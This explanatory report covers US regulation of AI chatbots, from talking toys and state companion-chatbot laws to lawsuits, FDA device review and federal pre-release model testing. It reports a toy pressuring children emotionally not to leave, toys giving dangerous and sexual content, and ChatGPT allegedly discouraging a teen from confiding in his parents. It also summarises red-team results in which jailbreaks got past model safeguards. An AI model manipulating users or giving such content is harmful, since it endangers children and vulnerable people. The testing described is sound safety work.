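The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods such as cots, heaters and toys. It can set mandatory standards, ban dangerous products and work with customs officers to stop shipments. In the first half of 2025 it issued 498 violation notices for toys, 65 of them for too much lead, according to the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) in its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Almost all recalls are voluntary, because the commission must go through a hearing before it can order one.

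The Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority over chatbots is doubtful, partly because the 1972 law that created it defines a consumer product as an "article" or a component of one, and does not mention software. Software that makes a heater overheat is easy to treat as a faulty component, but a chatbot opened in a web browser is harder to describe as an article.

The second reason is the kind of harm involved. The law defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. This definition probably excludes a companion app that worsens a teenager's loneliness. A talking bear that teaches a five-year-old to light a match is more likely to be covered, because the voice is part of a physical toy and the possible injury is a burn. The maker could still argue that the toy only supplied information, as a book might.

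### What an AI teddy bear has to pass

Toys face some of the strictest product safety rules in the United States. A maker or importer must send a children's toy to a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which checks for hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, loose magnets and accessible batteries. The materials may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, and the paint no more than 90. Eight phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, may not exceed 0.1%. The company then certifies that the toy complies, without needing CPSC approval.

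None of these tests covers what a toy says. It is illegal to sell a toy bear with too much lead in its paint, but no federal toy standard stops a company from selling one that explains sexual bondage to a child if it passes the physical tests. A separate federal privacy law requires parental consent before an online service collects personal data from children under 13, but it does not govern what the service says to them.

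The bear in this example is a real product. For their 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four chatbot toys and tried them as a family might. One could not stay online long enough to be useful. They asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 where the toy allowed it. They also noted how each toy responded when they tried to leave, what it recorded, and what parents could control.

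Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, refused most questions about dangerous objects. Miko 3, a $199 robot for ages 5 to 10, usually told the researchers to ask a grown-up, but it did suggest where to find matches. More troublingly, when they tried to stop playing, it once shook its head with a frightened expression and another time said it would be "very sad" if the user went away.

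Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, did worst. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It said where to find knives, pills and matches, and when the researchers switched it to another company's model, it explained how to strike a match. In longer conversations it described sexual positions and role play between teachers and students, and it brought up some of these subjects without being prompted.

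The researchers were adults who pressed the toys on subjects a small child would be unlikely to raise, and they acknowledged that the same question could get a different answer each time. Their results show that the toys could fail badly, but not how often a toy would fail with an ordinary child, which makes the method closer to a misuse test than to a consumer test.

In the tests, all three toys tended to avoid mature topics early in a conversation, and Kumma became explicit only later. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. A laboratory that asked each toy a hundred questions, restarting it every time, might have passed all three.

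FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys after the report, and OpenAI cut off the company's access. In December 2025, Mattel delayed an AI toy it was planning with OpenAI. The National (2025) reported the delay alongside calls to make it permanent.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026 (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a $120 panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives, and a plastic bunny from Alilo, sold for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. After the first tests, Alilo had told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Outside testing seems to have improved Kumma, but Alilo went on selling a toy that still failed, and no authority had to confirm that either company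 had fixed its product.

Safety testing can also be missed when one company makes the AI model and another makes the toy. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies build children's products on its models, under a policy that requires them to keep minors safe. In March 2026 PIRG reported finding more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT. Its researchers built chatbots for a teddy bear in 15 minutes and found that major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The model's maker relies on the toy company to make the finished product safe for children, and federal law does not require the toy company to test whether it is safe.

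### Retailers and California's toy ban

In November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent testing showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age range as 16 to 18. The age matters because the law requires the laboratory tests only for products intended mainly for children of 12 or under, although the CPSC considers a product's marketing as well as its label. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to follow the law, and eBay said that it complies with the law and keeps its policies under review. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), on the trade blog toynews-online.biz, says that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed two of the toys that PIRG had tested.

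Under a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, nobody may make or sell a toy containing a companion chatbot in the state from 1 January 2027 until the end of 2030. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

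That last condition may create a loophole. Miko 3 usually did not retain what a user had told it from one prompt to the next, so its maker might argue that it could not sustain a relationship, even though it called itself the user's friend and companion. A company could also weaken a toy's memory to avoid the ban, but the toy might still tell a child where to find knives.

Senator Steve Padilla's office justified the ban in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* by pointing to toys that discuss sex and give children dangerous advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported the ban, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the bill would deny children useful technology and discourage investment. PIRG itself sees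 possible educational benefits, such as help with learning a language.

The objection has some merit, because the maker of a safe toy can't get an exemption by proving that it is safe. The coalition's demand that toys stay off sale until they pass independent tests is closer to the rule for medicines. But there is no agreed test for conversational toys yet, and a temporary ban at least gives researchers time to work on one. In early December, consumer advocates were urging more states to adopt bans, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

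### State laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's first such law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), followed in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, such as referring them to a crisis line. California's law also sets rules for users the company knows are minors, including reminders to take a break. It lets injured users sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

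Neither law requires a company to test whether its procedure works. A company could publish a protocol for referring suicidal users to a helpline without measuring how often its chatbot recognises such users. An earlier version of the California bill would have required independent audits, according to an analysis from the state legislature, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. As an incentive, a 2025 Utah law gives makers of mental health chatbots a possible legal defence if, among other things, they test their product before release and regularly afterwards.

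California's second law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes furthest. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must write a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed version. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* requires the assessment to summarise the company's evaluations of several kinds of harm, including physical injury and severe psychological harm, and to describe its methods. If the company used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no tests of its own. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks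 it found. The definition of a companion chatbot probably covers general products such as ChatGPT.

This is the closest thing in American consumer law to a required safety test for chatbots, but it demands far less than drug approval. The law does not specify which tests to run or what result is needed to pass, and no official has to read the assessment before the product is released. A companion app that admits only adults needs no assessment. Independent audits start in 2029, and from then on a new chatbot will need one before its release. The auditor checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and reviews the company's own testing. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include most makers of companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

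| | California SB 243 | New York | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules start | January 2026 | November 2025 | July 2027 |
| Telling users it is AI | If they might think it is human | At the start and every three hours | Periodically, for children |
| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol | Protocol | Protocol, plus an alert to parents or a direct link to a helpline |
| Limits for minors | Break reminders, no sexual images | None | One hour per session and two per day by default, no simulated romance |
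| Before release | No test | No test | Written risk assessment |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and harmed children |

Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue if, for example, the company has no crisis protocol or its chatbot encourages self-harm. Families cannot sue under this law merely because the company skipped the risk assessment.

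The transition between the two California laws seems to contain a mistake. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so it takes effect by default on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement rules start. Unless legislators fix this, children in California may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

According to a separate analysis for the California State Assembly, industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft too prescriptive, and a start-up group said the draft's costs would fall hardest on small companies. The final law partly addresses the second complaint by delaying audits for smaller companies. It also requires audits every two years, instead of every year as in an earlier version described by the California State Senate.

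### Lawsuits in place of tests

Because no test is required before release, courts have become one of the main places where a chatbot's safety is examined. The two best-known cases concern teenagers who died by suicide.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, and Google in 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, had formed a romantic and sexual attachment to one of the app's characters. When he told it he was struggling, it did not direct him to the help he needed, according to Children Now's *SB 867* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

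Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, from confiding in them and offered to draft a suicide note. They also accuse OpenAI of compressing months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Lecher mentions neither a verdict nor a settlement in a September 2026 account of the law named after Adam.

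Both families relied partly on product liability, the law that lets people sue over injuries from defective products such as a faulty ladder. Depending on the state, a design can be defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or if a practical alternative would have prevented the harm at reasonable cost. Under the strictest form, the family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but must show that the defect contributed to the death. Focusing on design choices, such as a chatbot's memory or its failure to end a dangerous conversation, also helps plaintiffs answer the defence that a chatbot's words are protected speech.

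On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That week Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan alleged that ChatGPT had helped her cut her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to nothing before she died. No court has tested that claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*.

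Legal pressure can change products. In late 2025, Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. But a lawsuit starts after someone has been hurt, and the family has to prove the case, whereas the company has the burden of proof for a new drug.

The evidence is also much weaker than in a typical drug case. Patients who sued over Vioxx could cite the drug's randomised trials, and Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims. The Raines have a record of one boy's conversations, which may show that ChatGPT behaved badly but cannot show how many similar teenagers would have died without it. Lawyers can demand a company's internal safety tests, which could provide some of the missing evidence if the company ran any.

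## When must a health AI product be reviewed as a medical device?

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Two chatbots with the same model and the same answers can therefore face different rules if one is marketed as a treatment and the other as a companion. Products that need FDA review usually go through a less demanding review than new drugs, because the maker can often rely on the product's similarity to an older device.

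### How a maker's wording decides

The legal definition of a device covers any machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, explains how the agency distinguishes such software from devices.

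The FDA does not plan to examine low-risk products that make only wellness claims. A maker may say that its product promotes relaxation, helps manage stress or improves concentration, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It may still say, in one of the FDA's examples, that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle.

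Suppose a company builds one chatbot and sells it under three descriptions:

| Description | FDA review before sale? |
|---|---|
| A friendly companion that helps you unwind and manage stress | No, if it is low risk |
| An assistant that answers questions on any subject, including your health | Not in practice so far |
| A therapy app that treats depression | Yes |

The companion would probably count as low risk. The FDA asks whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology, such as lasers, that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of products that are not low risk are all physical, including sunlamps, implants and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity. A companion that encouraged a suicidal user might not be low risk under the technology criterion, but the guidance does not mention chatbots or AI. The FDA also warns that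 being covered by the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

General assistants are the hardest products to classify. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, one day after the FDA issued the guidance. The company says the product is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026) suggested that professional use of it could bring OpenAI under the FDA's authority. A disclaimer does not settle whether the product is a medical device, because the FDA can also infer intended use from its advertising, its design and how the company sells it. If a man asks about his chest pain and the chatbot tells him to stay at home, it has done much the same job as a triage nurse, regardless of its terms of use.

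The FDA can change which health products need review as medical devices without a new law. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, for selling a blood pressure feature without authorisation. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) contrasts the letter with the company's improved situation since the agency loosened its policy. Under the January guidance, a wristband's estimate of blood pressure can be a wellness feature if the maker offers it only for wellness and not to guide treatment. Numbers that look like clinical readings must have some validation, which can be the maker's own testing.

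Congress made a separate exception for software that supports doctors' decisions, provided the doctor can independently check the basis for a recommendation, so a chatbot that advises patients does not qualify. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns companies that the FDA is more likely to call their software a device the more of a "black box" it is to clinicians. In January the agency relaxed its policy here too, and it no longer enforces device rules on software for offering a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The new policy on two radiology uses reverses the FDA's 2022 position, according to the researcher Bill Lotter, interviewed in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. A Senate committee wants the agency to stay within the limits Congress set on such tools, according to CAP's *FDA modernization proposals target AI,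 digital tools*.

### Three routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and many in the lowest class need no review. For most others, the maker uses one of three review routes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted how many of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list from 1995 to 2023 went through each route.

| Route | Suitable for | What the maker must show | AI devices |
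|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A device similar to one already on sale | It is substantially equivalent to the earlier device | 668 |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, given controls that the FDA sets | 20 |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | 3 |

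Under the 510(k) route, the maker picks an earlier device with the same intended use, called the "predicate". If the new device's technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For software that reads X-rays, this often means running it on stored images and comparing its results with experts' readings.

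510(k) clearance, which relies on a device's similarity to an earlier one (its predicate), requires weaker proof than approval of a new drug, whose maker must show in controlled trials that patients benefit. A generic drug can also rely on an earlier product, but it must contain the same active ingredient, whereas a new AI device can rely on a predicate that runs entirely different software. That predicate may itself have reached the market because it resembled an older device, and it's possible that no maker in the chain ever had to show that patients did better. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing in people.

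The FDA can still ask for clinical evidence. In 2024 it used the 510(k) route to clear Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with depression who already take an antidepressant. The app offers fixed exercises and short lessons, and does not converse with users. Its makers had tested it against a sham app in a randomised trial. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker kept by an app maker, reports that the agency cleared Motivista, an app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, by the same route in July 2026.

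A De Novo applicant has no predicate, so it must make the case for its device directly. Natural Cycles, a contraception app, took this route. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later products can use the device as their predicate. In 2020 the agency granted one for EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and some later psychiatric apps used the device class that this created.

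Premarket approval is the device review closest to drug approval, but the law gives the FDA more room to decide what evidence is enough. "Valid scientific evidence" for a device can include well-documented case histories, which on their own would not be enough to approve a drug.

### How much testing AI devices have had

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76% were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Most are tools for professionals rather than patients.

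Few AI medical devices cleared by the FDA have a public record of trials that measured whether patients did better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start. Three devices had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

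The title slightly overstates the problem. A search of registries misses tests that a company ran on stored scans and sent only to the FDA, and such tests are reasonable for some tools. Proving that software accurately measures the angle of a bone on an X-ray doesn't require a trial that counts deaths. A tool that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients needs more than proof of accuracy, because an accurate warning doesn't help patients if staff ignore it.

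Makers do not always report even the simpler tests. In the set of 691 devices, the FDA's public summaries described a type of study for only 368, and six of those were randomised trials. Only 31 summaries gave participants' demographics, so a reader usually cannot tell whether the software works equally well across groups of patients. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* examined 61 devices that went through ordinary 510(k) review. Makers reported a prospective trial for five, an analysis of existing patient data for 44, and no clinical testing for 12.

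Recalls give a rough idea of how often devices go wrong after authorisation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, and that half of those recalls came within about 14 months of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported a clinical performance study. The true failure rate could be higher, since newer devices had had little time to fail and unnoticed errors don't lead to recalls. But a recall can be a software fix, and few AI devices have left the market permanently.

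A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. This does not prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test carefully may also write better software. But it weakens the argument that similarity to an older device is an adequate substitute for testing.

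### The first language model cleared for patients

The FDA has cleared one device known to use a large language model to talk to patients, and it is available only by prescription. The device, UpDoc, helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. The company applied on 29 September 2025, and the agency found the app "substantially equivalent" on 23 December, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. UpDoc did not announce the clearance until June 2026, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

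The FDA cleared UpDoc in the same category as drug dose calculators. Patients talk to the app by voice or text, and it guides them through insulin adjustments under their doctor's plan. The language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The algorithm always produces the same dose from the same inputs, so a reviewer can check it like any other calculator. A model that chose doses itself would be much harder to compare with an existing device.

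Accounts differ on whether the FDA has authorised a device powered by a language model. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* states that it had authorised none by September 2026. UpDoc's listing as a dose calculator may explain the discrepancy, since that category does not indicate that a device uses a language model.

No generative AI product for a mental health condition had FDA authorisation as of 29 September 2026, according to Moen's tracker. The start-up RecovryAI has a chatbot that guides patients through the first 30 days after joint replacement surgery. The FDA gave the chatbot "breakthrough" status in early 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *FDA Grants Breakthrough Status to Post-Surgery AI Chatbot* (2026). That status gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority in the queue, but it does not allow the company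 to sell the device.

### Agreeing to software changes in advance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application, which could mean frequent applications for software that its maker might want to improve every month. The maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan in the original application, describing the future changes, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

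For example, the plan for an app that examines photographs of moles might allow the company to retrain the software for new phone cameras, as long as the new version still detects at least 95% of melanomas in a fixed set of test images. If a new version detected only 93%, the company could not release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to start diagnosing eczema, because that would be a new intended use.

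UpDoc has such a plan. The FDA confirmed in its clearance letter that the company needs no new 510(k) for changes consistent with the plan, but still needs one for a major change in intended use. A drug company has less freedom to change its product.

These change control plans work best when the device maker controls the software. If a company rents its language model from OpenAI or Google, the supplier may alter or retire the model, and a plan written for the company's own updates may not cover that. The FDA has asked for advice on such changes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The Senate health committee praised change control plans in February 2026 but said the FDA's AI framework did not yet address generative AI, according to Innolitics' *US Senate Mandates New Tailwinds for AI/ML Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

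### What followed the meeting on AI therapy

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's committee of outside advisers on digital health met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The agency asked them to consider an imaginary chatbot that treats adults with depression, first on prescription and then without one. By late September 2026 the FDA had issued no guidance on digital mental health and had not scheduled another committee meeting, Moen reports. It has listed a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as "under construction", with no publication date.

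In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. The paper asks for comments and sets no policy. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, the amount of evidence needed would depend on how directly a device tells people to act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high on this scale, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank.

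Testing would resemble a doctor's training. The maker would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on a large set of benchmark cases to check whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its role, admits uncertainty and gives consistent answers in long conversations. The product would also lose marks for sending people to hospital unnecessarily. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, which could range from old patient records to actors playing patients to a prospective study with real patients.

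Much of this would suit a general chatbot, but the FDA could require it only of products that count as devices.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, supports the idea, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of the software at one time, whereas monitoring continues as the software and its users change. This is a good reason to monitor a therapy chatbot, but not to skip a controlled trial of it. Depressed people often get worse, and some attempt suicide, with or without an app. Without a comparison group, harm from the chatbot could look like the illness itself, a problem similar to the one Vioxx posed.

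Under its TEMPO pilot, the FDA can let selected companies offer unauthorised devices to patients while collecting data. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits this to devices that do not pose a potential for serious risk. Patients must be under a clinician's supervision, and their care must fall under a particular federal payment programme. The eligible conditions include diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression and anxiety.

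Companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics committees, which are basic protections in a drug trial. The agency suggests that applicants propose performance goals and a statistical plan, and report problems at intervals such as every six months, but its suggestions do not include a comparison group. The FDA expects participants to apply for normal authorisation eventually.

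In July 2026 the FDA named the glucose monitor company Dexcom as the first participant. The agency plans to accept up to about ten participants in each of four clinical areas. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that there were at least four by September, including the mental health companies Limbic and SonderMind. It also cites critics who object that the companies largely define their own safety limits.

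The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Healthcare provider groups want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for how generative AI devices perform, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Another top priority is finalizing the agency's general guidance on applications for AI devices, which has been a draft since January 2025.

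### Device rules in Britain and the EU

British and EU law also start from the maker's intended purpose, so a company can keep a companion chatbot outside device rules there by describing it the same way. The main difference is who checks a product that counts as a device. In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to a class that a notified body must assess, so the maker cannot certify it alone. The maker must also produce a clinical evaluation, which can sometimes rely on data from an equivalent device, but under stricter conditions than the previous EU rules set.

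Britain has kept a version of the older European rules, under which makers could certify much stand-alone software themselves. Higher-risk devices need a certificate from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Limbic obtained one in 2023 for a chatbot that collects information from people seeking talking therapy on the National Health Service.

In 2024 the MHRA also opened the AI Airlock, in which small groups of companies test AI devices under supervision while officials look for gaps in the rules. One question it examines is how to detect statements that a language model has made up. Unlike TEMPO, the Airlock does not exempt companies from authorisation, so their devices must still meet the ordinary requirements before sale.

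## What does the US government test before a model is released, and can it stop the release?

The US government tests some of the most capable AI models before release, mainly to find out how much they could help hackers or people trying to build weapons. Developers take part voluntarily, and no federal law makes a release depend on the results. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market three days after launch, and OpenAI delayed the public release of another at the White House's request.

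### The testing centre

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute. His administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and changed the name again to CAISSI in autumn 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in federal policy, from questions such as whether AI follows human values to protection against cyberattacks.

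The centre cannot force developers to hand over models, so it depends on agreements. NIST signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for publishing the test results and that other frontier developers had not signed. In May 2026 several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

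Two reports that the American and British institutes published in late 2024 show what this testing involved. The first covered a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before its release, the institutes tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The American team tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get an answer the model should refuse, and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had already released the model when the report came out, which it was entitled to do because the tests had no pass mark.

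In the second report, OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. This was evidence that hacking ability was rising, but the institutes set no level at which a model should not be released.

The centre can also test models without the developer's agreement if anyone can download them. In September 2025 it reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI was far ahead.

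The centre has since stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. Its annual budget is $10 million, a third of what Prasad and Makary estimate even a cheap pivotal drug trial costs. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

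### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

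Critics worry that political appointees could influence findings on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften those findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that being close to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The second argument has some force, because a warning is more useful if it reaches somebody who can act on it, and Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices were the ones that asked OpenAI to limit its June release. But the critics' worry is harder to dismiss now that publication has ended. The head of the FDA is also a political appointee, but the agency must apply a standard set by law and publishes its reviews of the new drugs it approves, so outsiders can compare its decisions with the evidence. If a White House official changed the conclusion of an unpublished AI test, outsiders could not tell.

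### Executive Order 14409

The testing arrangements in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, cover only hacking. That spring, Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public after the model reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in big technology companies' software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix the flaws.

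The order gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified hacking tests and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. A public release could therefore come well over 30 days after the government first gets access.

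The FDA can stop a drug trial during its own 30-day review, but the order gives the government no similar power over a model. The order doesn't specify what should happen if officials find something alarming, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, made the same comparison, arguing that the order did not create an "FDA for AI", according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, a report on the conservative media site NewsBusters. Sacks said that cutting the period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 let companies take part without delaying releases. He is right that the order is far from drug approval, since a developer can sell a model without ever contacting the government.

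The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order also provided no new money.

The order does not name CAISI or give it a defined role. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST.

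Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which the department used ten days later.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework is not classified, but the White House declined to release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

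The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies that might take part. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, and appears not to have done so since.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. The case for checking a model before release is therefore strongest for open models. The exemption is easier to defend while open models are weaker than the best closed ones, but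 it would become riskier if they caught up.

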